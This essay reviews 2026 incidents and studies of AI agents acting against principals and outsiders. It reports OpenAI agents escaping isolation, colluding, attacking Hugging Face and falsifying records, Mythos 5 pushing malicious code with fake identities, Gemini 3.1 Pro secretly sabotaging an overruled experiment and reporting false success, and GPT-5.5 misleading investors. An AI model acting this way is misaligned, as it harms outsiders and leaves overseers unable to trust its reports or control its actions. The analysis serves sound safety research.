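In July 2026, OpenAI tested the ability of tens of thousands of agents to exploit weaknesses in software, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt worked on the investigation with two METR staff members.

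Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked, rather than to steal answers, which they already had. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

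METR found that, of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because they expected it to help the common effort to cheat and were inclined to help their peers. Some took part in experiments that risked making them fail their own tasks, so each agent's desire for its own high score cannot explain everything they did.

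The agents also falsified records of their actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all of them small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and seldom seemed to want to deceive people. But human investigators had to rely on the same records, so the false entries could have misled them too.

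The agents were trying to shirk, since they wanted credit from OpenAI, their principal, for work they had not done. To get it, they partly betrayed OpenAI, taking away some of its control by escaping their isolation and corrupting its records. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July, a period that METR did not examine.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model behind most of the activity as an internal prototype not intended for release.

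### Attacking a stranger to finish a task

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had open internet access and some of their usual safeguards switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 actions that went beyond the task and affected real people or organisations. These occurred in ten of the runs, and Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

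In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 did all this to complete the task it had been set, so if anything it was trying too hard, not shirking. Betrayal is a poor description too, because it did not try to break out of the test environment or attack UK AISI's own systems. It behaved more like a salesman who bribes a customer to meet his quota. METR (2026) calls this "overreach" and rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and, separately, by how much it did to conceal its actions.

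UK AISI set up some of the runs incorrectly, which led Mythos 5 to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it also overreached in some runs where it had everything it needed.

The model might be excused if it thought the maintainer was fictional, and its reasoning did describe the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this excuse for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

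With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every trial. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five of the six other models tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

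The model often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer fictional. For example, it treated a file meant for AI programming tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task.

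This partly confirms Greenblatt's account, although the models he had seen justified stopping early, while Mythos 5 justified going further. In both cases, the model answered a direct question more accurately than its conduct suggested it would. But Järviniemi and colleagues studied cybersecurity exercises, so their figures do not show whether models now oversell ordinary work more or less than in April.

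Anthropic reached similar conclusions about four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' computers during tests. It found that the models showed bias in reasoning about whether the internet was real, and were recklessly willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

### What stopped the models that stopped

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

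| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
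| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same perfect score for different reasons. In the betrayal condition, an agent that sees practical obstacles has a low chance of success, *p*, and one that objects to the act has a high aversion, *I*. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected to fail. A more skilled agent with the same inclinations would expect to fail less often. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why OpenAI's more capable models attacked more.

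Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5. They also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it saw were fabricated.

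### Experiments that set agent against principal

In these incidents, the agents' goal was to pass a test their principals had set. Other researchers have deliberately given models a reason to oppose their principals. Phelps and Ranson's 2023 shopping experiment was an early attempt, but its models had little to gain and few ways to misbehave. Later experiments give a model a job, colleagues, a history and the ability to change things.

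In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI company. In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The project leader overruled Gemini and restricted where it could post. Gemini secretly arranged for the experiment to have no effect and reported a successful run. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked detailed questions.

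This is sabotage, because Gemini intended the project to fail. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the fact in 11 of them. Only one of the other 11 models concealed an intervention, once in 20 runs. Open defiance was much more common. Nine of the models each blocked or altered the work without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team.

Defiance is much worse for a principal when the agent hides it. An employee who stops a project and says so has exceeded her authority, but her employer can overrule or dismiss her. If she hides that she stopped it, her employer keeps making decisions based on false results.

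Another scenario shows why loyalty to the principal is not enough. A founder who was closing his company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money remained. The model sent 11 of them a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It later drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet when he asked. It refused only his request to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. The founder suffered almost no agency loss, because the model did almost everything he asked, but the investors were harmed. In another run, the same model warned the investors even though the founder did not want it to.

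Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted them to particular models, so their rates do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use or which company's models are safest. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model, though it was only slightly more likely to hide its sabotage in the runs where it said it suspected one.

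UK AISI has tried to make such experiments more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work at an AI company. The tested models could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real use. The scenarios vary how much freedom the model has and whether it faces replacement. UK AISI has also developed a test that starts a model partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research, to see whether it continues.

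### A small aim and a large breach

Greenblatt's cases mostly fit the idea that the loss is proportionate to the misalignment. A model with a somewhat excessive tendency to make its work look good does part of a task badly, and its user loses that part and some time. The harm could be much larger only where other work depends on that part, as in safety research.

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit so well. Passing a test is a modest ambition, and it is close to what OpenAI had asked for. The betrayal condition helps to explain how it could lead to a serious breach. Take an agent with an impossible task, and let a pass be worth 1 to it and a fail 0. If it behaves honestly it will fail, so *S* is 0. If it cheats and the attempt comes to nothing it will also fail, so *F* is 0. Suppose that its aversion to attacking an outsider is 0.05. It attacks once

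*p* > (0 + 0.05 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.05.

A 6 per cent chance that the attack will help is enough for the agent to attack. If the task were solvable and the agent expected to pass honestly 80 per cent of the time, *S* would be 0.8 and the threshold would rise to 0.85. If a failed attack were as bad for the agent as a pass was good, *F* would be −1, and the threshold would be about 0.53 even for the impossible task. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the agents' willingness to help one another. But it shows that an agent without a large ambition can still do something drastic if it has nothing to lose and cares little about the people it would harm.

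Whether the harm was out of proportion to the divergence of goals therefore depends on how we measure that divergence. The agents and OpenAI differed only slightly in what they wanted from the test, which makes the breach look disproportionate, but they differed a great deal if we also count how little weight the agents gave to Hugging Face's property. We face the same choice of measure with the contractor who cares about everything except drainage. A developer who checks only that an agent wants to do its task well would miss this kind of misalignment, because Mythos 5 would have passed that check.

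Agency loss is also the wrong measure for much of this harm, because the targets, a company and a volunteer, had not delegated anything. They could not protect themselves by declining to use the agent.

### Agents that still get caught

None of these agents was superhuman at everything, but their behavior shows some things that people could previously only argue about. An agent pursuing a narrow aim can commit a serious breach without any desire for power. Agents that were supposed to be isolated can find one another and cooperate, and some will do so even when it leaves them worse off. How a model answers a question about right and wrong can be a poor predictor of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

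These incidents can't show what an agent would do with an excellent chance of taking control, because none of the agents had one. Mythos 5 failed because a person looked carefully at its code, and UK AISI says that little separated success from failure in several cases. Observers also see only the misconduct that agents fail to hide. Greenblatt points out that if scheming systems avoid getting caught, the world looks the same as it would if AI systems were safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, so their exposure is weak evidence of how easily investigators would expose agents that tried to hide.

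The incidents also don't prove that more capable agents will behave worse. Some of the failures came from bad reasoning, which greater capability might correct. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did.

The frequency of such conduct is also hard to apply to other agents, because it depends so much on opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, which found four serious incidents, or about one in 120 million, and no others as bad. Anthropic had found three of them among 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. In UK AISI's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access and set a very hard task, Mythos 5 overreached in about one run in five.
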